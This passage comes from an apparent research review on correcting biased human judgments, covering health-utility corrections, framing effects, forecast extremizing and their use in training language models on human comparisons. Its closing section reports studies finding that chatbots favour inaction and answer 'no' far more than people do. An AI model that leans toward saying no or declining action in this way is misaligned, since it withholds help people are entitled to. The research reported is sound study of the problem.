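Halving is the riskier of the two fixed corrections. Doubling removes a large error on hard tasks and adds a small one on easy tasks, so it lowers the mean squared error if more than about 7% of tasks are hard. Halving triples the error on hard tasks and helps only if fewer than 1% of tasks are hard. Both limits are far from the three-quarters rule for subtracting a fixed amount from a rating, because a small mistake about a low probability causes a large mistake about the value of the prize.

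An experiment could test whether this holds when people plan several steps ahead. Each simulated person would act in easy environments, where most moves succeed, and hard ones, where most fail, with the same reward in all. The learning system would use each model in the table, and also a conditional model that switches direction according to a label for each environment. The researchers would vary the share of hard environments and the accuracy of the labels, and measure the log loss and how well the inferred reward worked in new environments. The main result would be the share of hard environments at which each fixed correction becomes worse than no correction.

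A second stage could have real people play the lunar lander game. The researchers would tell players where to land, as Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue, and give them weak engines in some games and powerful ones in others. They would first have to check that players fall short with one and overshoot with the other. They could then fit a correction to each player's games with weak engines and use it to infer the landing site from that player's games with powerful ones.

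## Attempts to correct human judgments in health care, economics and forecasting

Health economists began correcting people's stated preferences for known biases long before anyone trained a chatbot on comparisons. Economists who study framing and researchers who pool forecasts have made similar attempts. Unlike the simulations, these studies involve real people, so researchers can't check a correction against the right answer except in forecasting. In the other fields, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether people's answers to two versions of the same question start to agree.

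### Putting a number on a state of health

Health services compare treatments by giving each year of life a value, from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health. The standard gamble is one way to find the value of a year with arthritis. A person imagines having arthritis for the rest of their life and considers a treatment that brings full health with probability p and otherwise death within a week. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at p = 0.9, a year with arthritis gets a value of 0.9 in the usual analysis.

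The usual analysis assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability, but prospect theory implies that 0.9 is too high, for two reasons. First, people tend to treat a 90% chance as if it were smaller. Second, if they think of arthritis as their normal condition, full health is a gain and death is a loss, so a loss-averse person demands better odds before accepting the gamble.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed undoing both effects with a formula:

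value = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Here w⁺ is the weight people give to the chance of a gain, w⁻ is the weight they give to the chance of a loss, and λ is loss aversion. Both weights have the form

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The formula sets λ at 2.25. For p = 0.9, the 90% chance of full health gets a weight of 0.71 and the 10% chance of death gets 0.17. The corrected value is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) = 0.65.

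This changes which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose a drug costs €7,000 a year and restores people with arthritis to full health. If a year with arthritis is valued at 0.90, each year on the drug adds 0.10 of a healthy year, at a cost of €70,000 per healthy year gained. At 0.65, it adds 0.35, and the cost falls to €20,000. A treatment that keeps people alive with arthritis becomes less attractive, because each year it adds counts for 0.65 instead of 0.90.

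Tversky and Kahneman had estimated the three parameters in 1992 from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles for money. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested the correction by comparing the standard gamble with a method that fixes the gamble and asks which certain outcome would be just as good. The two methods should give the same values but don't, and the correction removed the difference in their experiment. They offered the correction as a fallback for cases where an interviewer cannot go back over inconsistent answers with the person.

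### When the reference point decides the direction

The formula assumes that people see the gamble as a mixture of gain and loss. Someone who compares everything with death would see only gains, and someone who compares everything with full health would see only losses. *The construction of health state utilities* (van Osch, 2007) gives the formulas for these two cases, w⁺(p) for gains and 1 − w⁻(1 − p) for losses. The table applies all three formulas to a low and a high answer.

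| How the person sees the gamble | Answer of 0.20 becomes | Answer of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All gains | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| All losses | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Every version lowers the high answer. The first two raise the low answer, and the third lowers it. People overweight chances below about one in three, which makes low answers too low, but loss aversion makes them too high. Even with the same parameters for everyone, an analyst who is wrong about what people take as their starting point can correct a low answer in the wrong direction.

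Van Osch and three colleagues tested the corrections on 43 people who valued six states of arthritis. They compared the results with those of a second method, the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as the rest of their life with arthritis. If someone with 50 years left says 30 healthy years would be as good, the arthritis state gets a value of 30/50 = 0.6.

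Biases distort time trade-off values in both directions. People are reluctant to give up years because they are loss averse and because they pay most attention to the quantity they answer in, here years. This raises the values. Most people also care less about distant years than near ones and so give them up too easily, which lowers the values. Some researchers had suggested that these errors cancel out.

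The team could correct only for the last of them, by raising each person's value to a power r. With r = 0.8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.66, and with r = 1.2 it becomes 0.54. They estimated r for each person from 50/50 gambles over length of life. About 65% of people appeared to care less about later years and 25% to care more, so the correction raised some values and lowered others. The averages barely changed.

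The estimates of r may themselves be biased, because the analysis assumed that people treat a 50% chance as 50%. Under the standard parameters, they give it a weight of 0.42. A person who valued every year equally would then regard 21 certain years as equal to a 50/50 gamble between 50 years and death. The analysis would assign that person an r of 0.80, which was the median in the experiment. The typical person may therefore have had no such bias to correct.

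The gains version of the standard gamble agreed best with the time trade-off, while the mixed version gave considerably lower values. Van Osch and colleagues still preferred the mixed version, because they had asked participants to imagine the arthritis as their current condition. They concluded that the time trade-off is biased upward too. If they are right, the gains version agrees with the time trade-off because both are too high. But they did not directly measure loss aversion in the time trade-off, and they cite two earlier studies with similarly long periods of life that found no loss aversion.

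### Measuring each person's biases

Average parameters will be wrong for people whose biases run the other way, such as the loss-tolerant people in surveys about money. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion, probability weighting and attitudes to length of life separately for 97 students. The median λ was 2, close to the standard figure, but 13% of the students gave losses less weight than gains. For gains, 42% reversed the usual pattern of probability weighting by underweighting small chances and overweighting large ones. A person with γ = 1.3 treats a 90% chance as 93%, but the standard correction assumes they treat it as 71%.

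The researchers then corrected each student's answers in two ways. In one, they fitted standard curves, like the formula for w, to the student's choices. In the other, they used the measured weights directly and connected them with straight lines. The table shows the average values for the mildest of three health states.

| Correction | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.750 |
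| Fitted curves | 0.496 | 0.598 |
| Measured weights | 0.492 | 0.506 |

Only the measured weights made the two methods' results agree, and they did so for all three states. The fitted curves left a gap as large as the original, even though they also used each student's own choices. Knowing the direction of a person's bias was therefore not enough to correct it, because the correction also depended on the shape of the curve.

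The agreement did not show that the values were right. The official Dutch value for the same state, based on a national sample, is 0.876. The students' uncorrected values were already well below that, perhaps because the students were young and healthy, and the correction lowered them further. Lipman and colleagues call for more research on the low values. The gap does not prove that the corrected values are wrong, because the official value comes from uncorrected time trade-offs and may itself be too high.

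### Corrections that fail on a different question

Correcting for one bias can make answers less consistent if another is also present. In *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, Bleichrodt compared gambles resolved in one stage with theoretically equivalent gambles resolved in two. People's answers implied different values for the same state of health, and the difference grew after a correction for the usual pattern of probability weighting. Loss aversion is one possible explanation, since the correction did not remove it.

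Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, tried five combinations of loss weighting and probability weighting. Only one improved consistency, and it included loss weighting. Correcting for every known bias is therefore not always better than correcting for some.

Whether a correction helps can depend on how the question is asked. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, asked 65 economics students to value health states by five methods. Correcting the answers with prospect theory made them more consistent when one option was certain and the other was a gamble. When both options were gambles, the usual analysis already showed no inconsistency, and prospect theory did no better. One of the questions with two gambles asked what chance of full health would be as good as a 35% chance of living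 in the impaired state, with death as the alternative in both cases. If the answer is 28%, the usual analysis gives a value of 0.28/0.35 = 0.8. Asking people to compare two gambles may be safer than correcting their answers afterwards, because the analyst doesn't have to estimate anyone's bias.

A harder test of corrected values is whether they predict choices that were not used to make the correction. *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades, 2009) found that values based on prospect theory predicted people's risky choices about health significantly better than uncorrected values did, but predicted choices about when to be in good health no better. This suggests that the correction captured something real about how people respond to risk, but did not produce values that suit every decision.

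These corrections can be defended more modestly, without assuming that people have hidden, consistent preferences. A health service has to treat patients by one consistent set of values, and the formula turns inconsistent answers into such a set. Choosing the formula is then a judgment about how public decisions should be made. This defence avoids Infante and colleagues' objection to "true preferences", but under it, experiments on individuals cannot show that the corrected values are right.

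### Recovering preferences from choices that a frame disturbs

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) look for people whom the frame did not affect and learn from their choices, instead of estimating how large a person's bias is.

In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When they have to opt out, 65% allow it. Assume that the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and that no customer rejects an option because it is the default. Then the 40% who opted in would also have allowed the use of their data under the opt-out policy. Similarly, the 35% who opted out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. These consistent customers make up 75% of the total, and 40/75, or 53%, of them prefer to share their data.

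The method works even though each customer faces only one policy, which makes it impossible to observe who is consistent. But it depends on the assumption about direction. Suppose some customers always reject the default, perhaps because they distrust the company. The table shows three groups of 100 customers that produce the same data.

| | No contrary customers | 20 contrary customers | 30 contrary customers |
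|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Always refuse | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Follow the default | 25 | 45 | 55 |
| Reject the default | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Allow when they must opt in | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Allow when they must opt out | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Estimated preference for sharing among consistent customers | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| True preference for sharing among consistent customers | 53% | 57% | 67% |

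The estimate counts contrary customers as always allowing if they face the opt-in policy, and as always refusing if they face the opt-out policy. Random assignment splits contrary customers evenly between the two policies, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. Goldin and Reck prove that the estimate can err only in this direction. An estimate of 53% may therefore understate the majority among consistent customers, but it cannot show a majority for the wrong choice, a guarantee that few of the other corrections offer.

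The guarantee does not cover customers whose choices depend on the default. If nobody is contrary, the percentage of all customers who prefer to share their data must lie between 40% and 65%, because the 25% who follow the default could prefer either option. If some may be contrary, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Most people may even prefer an option that most people reject under both policies. Suppose 15 of 100 customers always refuse, 45 follow the default and 40 always choose against it. Then 40% allow the use of their data under one policy and 45% under the other, but all 85 whose choices depend on the default may want to allow it.

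Whether the assumption is plausible depends on why the frame works. If customers stick with the default because they never consider the alternative, nobody has a reason to reject the default. The assumption is less plausible when the frame acts through a bias that differs in direction between people. Goldin and Reck give the example of choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The frame is whether the earlier date is today or in the future, and the assumption holds only if nobody gives the present too little weight. Similarly, a frame that works by making people think of losses could push loss-averse and loss-tolerant people in opposite directions.

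The method also cannot detect a bias that affects people equally under both frames. For example, an impatient customer may choose the smaller, earlier sum whichever option is the default. The customer's choices then look consistent even though they go against the customer's long-term interest.

Researchers can learn about inconsistent people by comparing them with consistent people who share their age, income or other characteristics. They can also vary something, such as time pressure, that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck applied their approach to company pension plans with different default enrolment rules. They concluded that, under plausible assumptions, most employees preferred to enrol, but those likely to leave within two years disproportionately preferred not to. A correction that assumed every employee who did not enrol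 was mistaken would have been wrong for many of them.

### Making pooled forecasts more extreme

Forecasting has the advantage that the right answer eventually arrives. Researchers who ask many people how likely an event is often average their answers and then push the average toward 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. A common rule raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (average odds)^a

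With a = 2, a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or 84%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why moving an average forecast further from 50% can improve it. One reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two people start from even odds, then one reads a reliable poll and the other talks to campaign staff. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and each justifies a forecast of 70%, the average is also 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and arrive at 84%.

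The other reason is random error. It tends to lower high forecasts because they cannot go above 100%, like confidence ratings. Suppose two forecasters should both say 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. One overstates the odds by a factor of four and says 97%, and the other understates them by the same factor and says 69%. Their average is 83%. As with compression, averaging more forecasts would not remove this shortfall.

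Neither reason makes extremizing right for every group. If the two forecasters had read the same poll, the second would add no information and 70% would already be correct. If they had also read too much into it, and the poll justified only 60%, the average should move back toward 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) call this adjustment antiextremizing. In the simplest case, everyone starts from even odds and gives the same forecast. If the group has m independent pieces of equally strong evidence and each person overstates the logarithm of the odds by a factor k, the right power is

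a = m / k

If three forecasters each overstate by a factor of 1.5, their average needs a = 2 when they are independent and a = 0.67 when they share one source. The forecasters are overconfident in both cases and might give identical forecasts, but the average should be made more extreme in the first case and less extreme in the second.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that the adjustment should start from the base rate (how often such events usually happen) instead of from 50%. Suppose 10% of comparable companies go bankrupt, and two analysts with independent evidence both put one company's risk at 20%. Each analyst's evidence multiplies the odds of bankruptcy by 2.25, so together they justify a forecast of 36%. Extremizing away from 50% with a = 2 would instead lower the forecast to 6%. The power is right for two independent analysts, but starting from 50% lowers the forecast when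 their evidence should raise it.

Because outcomes become known, forecasters can choose the value of a that would have worked best on past questions, then check it on new ones. This is a much better test than checking whether two survey methods agree. But that value is fitted to one group answering one kind of question. If forecasters start sharing their evidence, m falls and the old value of a may overcorrect.

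### Tetlock's warning

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment*, found that experts who explained events with one big idea ("hedgehogs") did worse than more cautious experts who drew on several ("foxes"). In a preface to the book, quoted in *Opposing biases* (Collins, 2018), he writes that "good judgment requires balancing opposing biases". Making experts less confident is the obvious response to his finding, but he warns that focusing only on overconfidence and stubbornness invites overcorrection into underconfidence and volatility.

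Foxes made their own errors. Some were so open to different possibilities that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. For example, a fox might give three election candidates a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of winning, for a total of 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 makes the numbers consistent, at 40%, 33% and 27%, but the total alone does not show which estimates were too high.

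Suppose a hedgehog forecasts a 90% chance and a fox a 60% chance for events that happen 70% of the time. If a trainer worried about overconfidence teaches both to take the square root of their odds, the hedgehog's forecast improves to 75%, but the fox's worsens to 55%.

Collins adds that opposing biases make it easy to explain any bad decision after the fact. A failed gamble can be blamed on overconfidence, and turning down a good one on loss aversion. A developer who looks through a list of biases only after seeing a surprising judgment can therefore justify correcting it in either direction. The explanation would be testable if the developer decided which bias to expect before seeing the judgment.

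### People who correct their own judgments

A developer could warn raters about a bias and let them allow for it, instead of adjusting their judgments afterwards. Wegener and Petty (1995), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, proposed that people correct according to their own theory of the bias, including its direction and size. For example, someone who thinks that a holiday in Hawaii makes Indianapolis seem dull will rate Indianapolis higher to compensate, while someone who thinks that the pleasant mood carries over will rate it lower. In their experiments, people adjusted in the direction opposite to the bias they believed they had.

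This works only if the theory is right. If the holiday really does make Indianapolis seem dull, the second person's correction adds to the error. People can also correct for an influence that was not there. In a 1998 experiment by Petty, Wegener and White, people who thought carefully about a message were equally persuaded by a likeable and an unlikeable speaker. When asked not to let the speaker affect them, such people found the unlikeable speaker more persuasive. Among people who thought less carefully, the likeable speaker was more persuasive, and the same instruction reduced that advantage.

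People can also correct too little. In a recent experiment, about 200 participants repeatedly chose between options and learned the results from sources that inflated them by 3 points, deflated them by 3 points or reported them accurately. They first saw the true results alongside the reports, so they could learn how each source was biased. When they later saw only the reports, they adjusted for both biased sources in the right direction, but by less than 3 points.

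Correcting too little also distorted participants' view of the accurate sources. Suppose an option is worth 20 points and the inflating source reports 23. A participant who subtracts only 1.5 arrives at 21.5. If half the reports come from this source and half from an accurate one, the participant's estimate settles at about 20.75, so the accurate source seems to report 0.75 too little. Participants did tend to see an accurate source as biased in the opposite direction from the source it was paired with, and simulations of people who undercorrected produced the same pattern.

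A developer who warns raters about a bias needs to measure it again before correcting for it. Suppose raters overrate confident answers by 10 points, and a warning leads them to lower those ratings by 8. Subtracting the original 10 would then turn the remaining bias of +2 into one of −8.

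## Training language models on biased comparisons, with and without correction

A language model trained mostly on biased comparisons can end up giving the biased answer almost every time. Horter and colleagues produced this result on purpose, then tested how far they could prevent it by giving suspect comparisons less weight.

### Three biased labels for every sound one

The researchers used multiple-choice questions that tend to trigger known biases. In a famous example, people read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, which can't be more likely because it is a special case of the first.

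Most of the questions came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), who generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias, and used the other 29. A second dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases.

For each question, the researchers kept the sound answer and the answer a biased person would give. They then created four labels, or recorded picks, without human raters. Three of the four favoured the biased answer.

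A reward model trained on these labels with β = 1 gives the biased answer a lead of about 1.1, which matches its 75% share of the picks. But a chatbot optimised against that reward model learns to choose the higher-scoring answer almost always, rather than 75% of the time. In the experiment, it gave the sound answer to 1.8% of the test questions, compared with 42.4% before this training.

To correct for the bias, a second language model, the detector, estimates the probability D that each pick is biased, and the pick's β falls as D rises. For the larger dataset, the researchers set k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β drops sharply around D = 0.4. A pick with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and a pick with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. If the detector gave 0.3 to every sound pick and 0.5 to every biased one, the reward model would score the sound answer about 2.6 higher than the other answer, even though three of the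 four labels favoured the other answer.

The table shows how often the trained models gave the sound answer on the larger dataset.

| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | β set for each pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With the correction, the model did better than before training, even when five out of six labels were biased. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 worked about as badly as fixing it at 1, as expected if a single β only rescales the rewards. Choosing β at random for each question did no better, since random values favour neither answer.

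The gain also appeared with a different starting language model, which improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On BRU, the corrected model gave the sound answer 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% with a fixed β. That was 8.3 points higher than before training, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. The correction did not noticeably reduce performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

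This is strong evidence that down-weighting can work when a detector recognises the bias. However, the models only had to reply with the letter A or B, so the results are weaker evidence about the quality of longer answers.

### The detector supplies the direction

A further test on BRU suggests that the method is not safe for every direction of bias, even though a lower weight never turns a vote for one answer into a vote for the other. The researchers replaced the score for each pick with a score for the question alone, which measured how likely the question was to trigger a bias. The model then gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% without any correction and 54.6% when the score depended on the pick.

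Reducing the weight of every vote on a tempting question therefore achieved nothing. The gain came from knowing which answer was biased, so a detector that gets this backwards should do harm by the same mechanism. If it gave bias scores of 0.5 to the sound picks and 0.3 to the biased ones, the correction would increase the biased answer's lead from 1.1 to about 4.9.

On BRU, the detector was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the biased answer in 98% of pairs. For the larger dataset, Horter and colleagues needed a cheaper detector and used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They inverted its scores for the biases where 20 labelled examples showed that the scores pointed the wrong way. With this correction, it identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs.

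Twenty examples are enough to check the direction of a good detector, but not of a mediocre one. Suppose a developer inverts a detector whenever it is wrong on more than half of the examples. The table gives the probability that the developer will invert a detector that already pointed the right way.

| How often the detector is right | Chance that it is wrong on most of 20 examples |
|---|---|
| 55% | 25% |
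| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 80% | Less than 0.1% |

A detector that is right 60% of the time becomes right 40% of the time if it is inverted by mistake. With 20 examples per detector, the chance of a mistaken inversion is 13% for each one. With five such detectors, one per bias, the chance of inverting at least one by mistake is 49%. Using 100 examples per detector would cut the risk for each to less than 2%.

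More examples would not help when the same named bias runs in opposite directions on different questions. Overconfidence is one of the eight biases in BRU, and the biased answer to its questions is always the overconfident one. If real raters are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a detector built to flag overconfidence will give too little weight to sound votes on the easy ones. This problem can't show up in either dataset, because the researchers constructed the biased labels for each bias in only one direction.

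The inversion also relies on knowing which bias affects each comparison. Every test question had a bias label, but a real rater's choice between two chatbot answers doesn't, so a developer would have to identify the type of bias before choosing the detector's direction.

### Why poor detectors seemed harmless

The share of sound answers rose by more than 80 points for all 21 biases on which the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by one point or less for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that performance did not fall further even when the detector's accuracy was close to chance.

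The rate of sound answers on those four biases could hardly have fallen, because the corrected model was compared with a fixed-β model that gave sound answers only 1.8% of the time across all 29 biases. If each bias had the same number of test questions, the fixed-β model averaged at most 13% on the four, and the corrected model at most 14%. Before training, the model averaged 42.4% across all 29. Unless the four were unusually difficult for it then, training on badly corrected labels was probably much worse than not training at all.

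An experiment with equal numbers of sound and biased labels would be a better test, because the uncorrected model scored 47.9% in that condition and could still drop a lot. The researchers could deliberately reverse the detector for some biases, retrain the model and measure how much its score drops.

They tested how well the method tolerates random errors, but not errors of this kind. They added random noise averaging zero to the detector's scores and recalculated β for 2,900 pairs, without retraining the model. They then calculated the average amount by which the sound pick's β exceeded the biased pick's in pairs the detector ranked correctly, and divided it by the average gap in the wrong direction in pairs it ranked incorrectly. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12 as the detector's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. It stayed above 1, so a correct ranking still helped more, on average, than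 an incorrect one hurt.

Zero-mean noise moves a detector's accuracy toward chance, but it does not make the detector consistently wrong. Swapping the scores of the two answers in every pair would, because accuracy would fall from 83% to 17% and the ratio would become 1/1.84, or 0.54. The method's tolerance of noise therefore doesn't show that it tolerates a reversed bias.

### A training method that borrows from prospect theory

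A developer can also build a psychological theory into the training formula. *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with prospect theory. It uses a model of how people perceive gains and losses to train the chatbot to produce answers that people would value according to that model, rather than removing a bias from people's judgments.

The paper argues that some existing methods implicitly treat people as loss averse. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO assigns the value ln(1 / (1 + e^(−z))) to the preferred answer's lead z over the rejected one. Compared with no lead, a lead of +1 adds 0.38 to this value and a lead of −1 subtracts 0.62, so the loss counts about 1.6 times as much as the gain. For leads of +2 and −2, it counts about 2.5 times as much.

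KTO needs only approval or disapproval of single answers. Let r be the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, and let z₀ be the average r across the new model's answers. The values are

approved answer: λ_D / (1 + e^(−s × (r − z₀)))

disapproved answer: λ_U / (1 + e^(−s × (z₀ − r)))

where s sets how quickly the value levels off. Training raises these values by making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The ratio λ_U / λ_D plays the role of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's typical value for gambles was 2.25, but KTO sets both weights to 1 by default, which means no loss aversion at all.

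When there are equal numbers of approved and disapproved answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approved answers 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as disapproved ones. This means a λ between 0.67 and 1, whereas studies of money typically find a λ above 1. The table shows one language model's scores on a school mathematics test and a set of harder reasoning problems.

| λ (disapproved weight / approved weight) | Mathematics | Reasoning |
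|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The value closest to typical human loss aversion gave the worst reasoning score. The best setting also depended on the data, with approved answers needing a third more total weight than disapproved ones on one collection of human feedback and equal weight on another dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving disapproved answers more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic replies, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

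These tests count correct answers, so they do not show how people weigh a good reply against a bad one. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that the curve for monetary gambles is almost certainly wrong for text and that the right curve may vary between people and topics. Even for money, about half of the American public gives losses less weight than gains, so no single direction would fit everyone.

KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and raised the mathematics score in the table's experiment from 40.0 to 53.5. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to a dataset's own answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO's answers. The shape of the value curve matters, since replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the reasoning score from 52.6 to 6.1. But the default version has no loss aversion, so its success doesn't support the assumption that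 people are loss averse.

KTO also does not protect a chatbot from a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two answers, KTO with equal weights makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other answer. DPO can still favour the minority's choice if the original model favoured it strongly enough. In Horter and colleagues' data, the majority was biased on every question, so KTO would train the chatbot towards the biased choice.

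KTO also largely ignores examples for which r is very far from z₀, which helps when a few labels are wrong at random. This could hurt when labelers share a bias. As training makes the biased answer more likely, the few votes for the sound answer have less effect because KTO treats them like mislabeled examples.

### Rewards for stated confidence

When raters prefer a confident tone, training on their comparisons rewards a chatbot for overstating how sure it is. Calibrating the reward means changing it so that the chatbot scores highest when its stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right. A fixed penalty for confidence does this only if raters are always biased in the same direction.

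Suppose a chatbot states a probability c that its answer is right, and its reward falls by the squared gap between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chatbot then gets the highest reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. If raters add 0.4 × c to the reward on hard questions because they like confidence, the best c becomes 20 percentage points too high. If they subtract 0.4 × c on easy questions because confidence strikes them as arrogant, the best c becomes 20 points too low.

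A developer who has studied only hard questions deducts 0.4 × c everywhere.

| Question | True chance of being right | Best stated confidence, uncorrected | Best stated confidence after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The deduction makes the chatbot accurate on hard questions but doubles its error on easy ones. A user would see 50% in both cases and could no longer tell a guess from an answer that is almost certainly right.

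If the right answers are available, the developer can drop the raters' reaction to confidence and keep only the squared gap. The chatbot then does best by stating 50% and 90%, and the developer doesn't need to know which way the raters are biased. This works for questions about capital cities but not for advice on a wedding speech, because such advice has no recorded right answer.

### Changing the question or training the raters

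Developers can try to influence people's judgments to fit the formula, instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a computer game, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

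Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from the goal. On route A, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up ten moves away. On route B, it makes three moves, collects nothing and ends up four moves away. Route A has the better score so far, −1 against −3. But going straight to the goal from the end of route A gives a total of 39, compared with 43 from the end of route B. One person may prefer A for its score so far, and another may prefer B for its higher total. A system that assumes people compare scores so far will misinterpret the second person's choice.

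The researchers tried to move people toward each of these rules in three ways. First, they displayed the relevant figures next to each route, with about 40 people in each group. This worked for both rules, but a developer can do it only if they already know the reward.

The second was to teach people to calculate the figures themselves, with ten people per group. They followed both rules more closely in the game they had trained on. In a new game, the training on scores still had an effect but the training on good play did not. Participants found the second rule harder to follow and reported more trouble concentrating.

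The third was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly toward comparing scores. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, but with only nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

In another version of the game, some squares sent the vehicle to a random place. Good luck could then make a bad decision turn out well, so the researchers also considered a rule based on how promising the vehicle's final position was. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to use this rule, but the only significant shift was toward judging the quality of the decisions. A developer who rewords a question needs to check how the new wording affects people's answers.

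Training people to compare scores made their choices follow the assumed rule more closely, but the system inferred a less useful reward from those choices than from the choices of untrained people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the game's true rewards, so their results show that people can learn to apply a rule, but not that they become less overconfident or less sensitive to framing. Also, most chatbot training compares single replies, for which the rules are largely the same.

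Even so, changing the question, unlike correcting the answers, can reduce a bias without anyone knowing its direction. In DeKay's experiment, complete and matched descriptions reduced the framing effect from 24 points to 10. A developer could use such descriptions without estimating the direction of each rater's bias.

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings is a less certain remedy. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analysed both methods mathematically. They found that comparisons have an advantage when ratings are much more biased, but no provable advantage when both are equally biased and uncertain. Their analysis assumes that bias never changes which of two answers ranks higher on average. In one example, raters square the true value, so answers worth 0.5 and 0.9 get ratings of 0.25 and 0.81,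 and the better answer still ranks higher. A rater who ranks a worse but more modest answer first would violate this assumption.

Developers should also ask who the raters are and what instructions they receive. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly a form of survey research and that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in defining the population the raters represent and in checking that the questions measure what they are meant to measure. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, then filter out or merge their disagreements. Disagreement can be a sign that a bias differs between people, so a developer who removes it too early loses evidence about where a correction needs to change direction.

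Raters may also answer differently because they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach a system the norms they wanted it to follow. A correction based on people's everyday judgments could therefore be wrong for the same people when they work as raters.

### Biases that are stronger in chatbots than in people

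*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four chatbots on moral dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to stay in a job that you hate but that helps many people. The researchers varied whether helping others meant making a change, such as leaving a meeting, or carrying on, such as staying in the job.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or meant doing nothing new. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not. This is an extreme form of omission bias, a preference for inaction that people show in other dilemmas.

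The chatbots also leaned toward answering "no", however the question was worded. The researchers asked about everyday conflicts in two ways, once about doing something and once about not doing it. The difference between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four chatbots.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the chat version of one of the models, Llama 3.1, showed both biases, while the version without chat training showed neither. This suggests that chat training caused them, although such training involves more than human comparisons. Horter and colleagues' uncorrected model shows how comparisons could contribute, since it gave biased answers about 98% of the time after training on comparisons that favored them 75% of the time. The four chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, and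 newer ones may behave differently.

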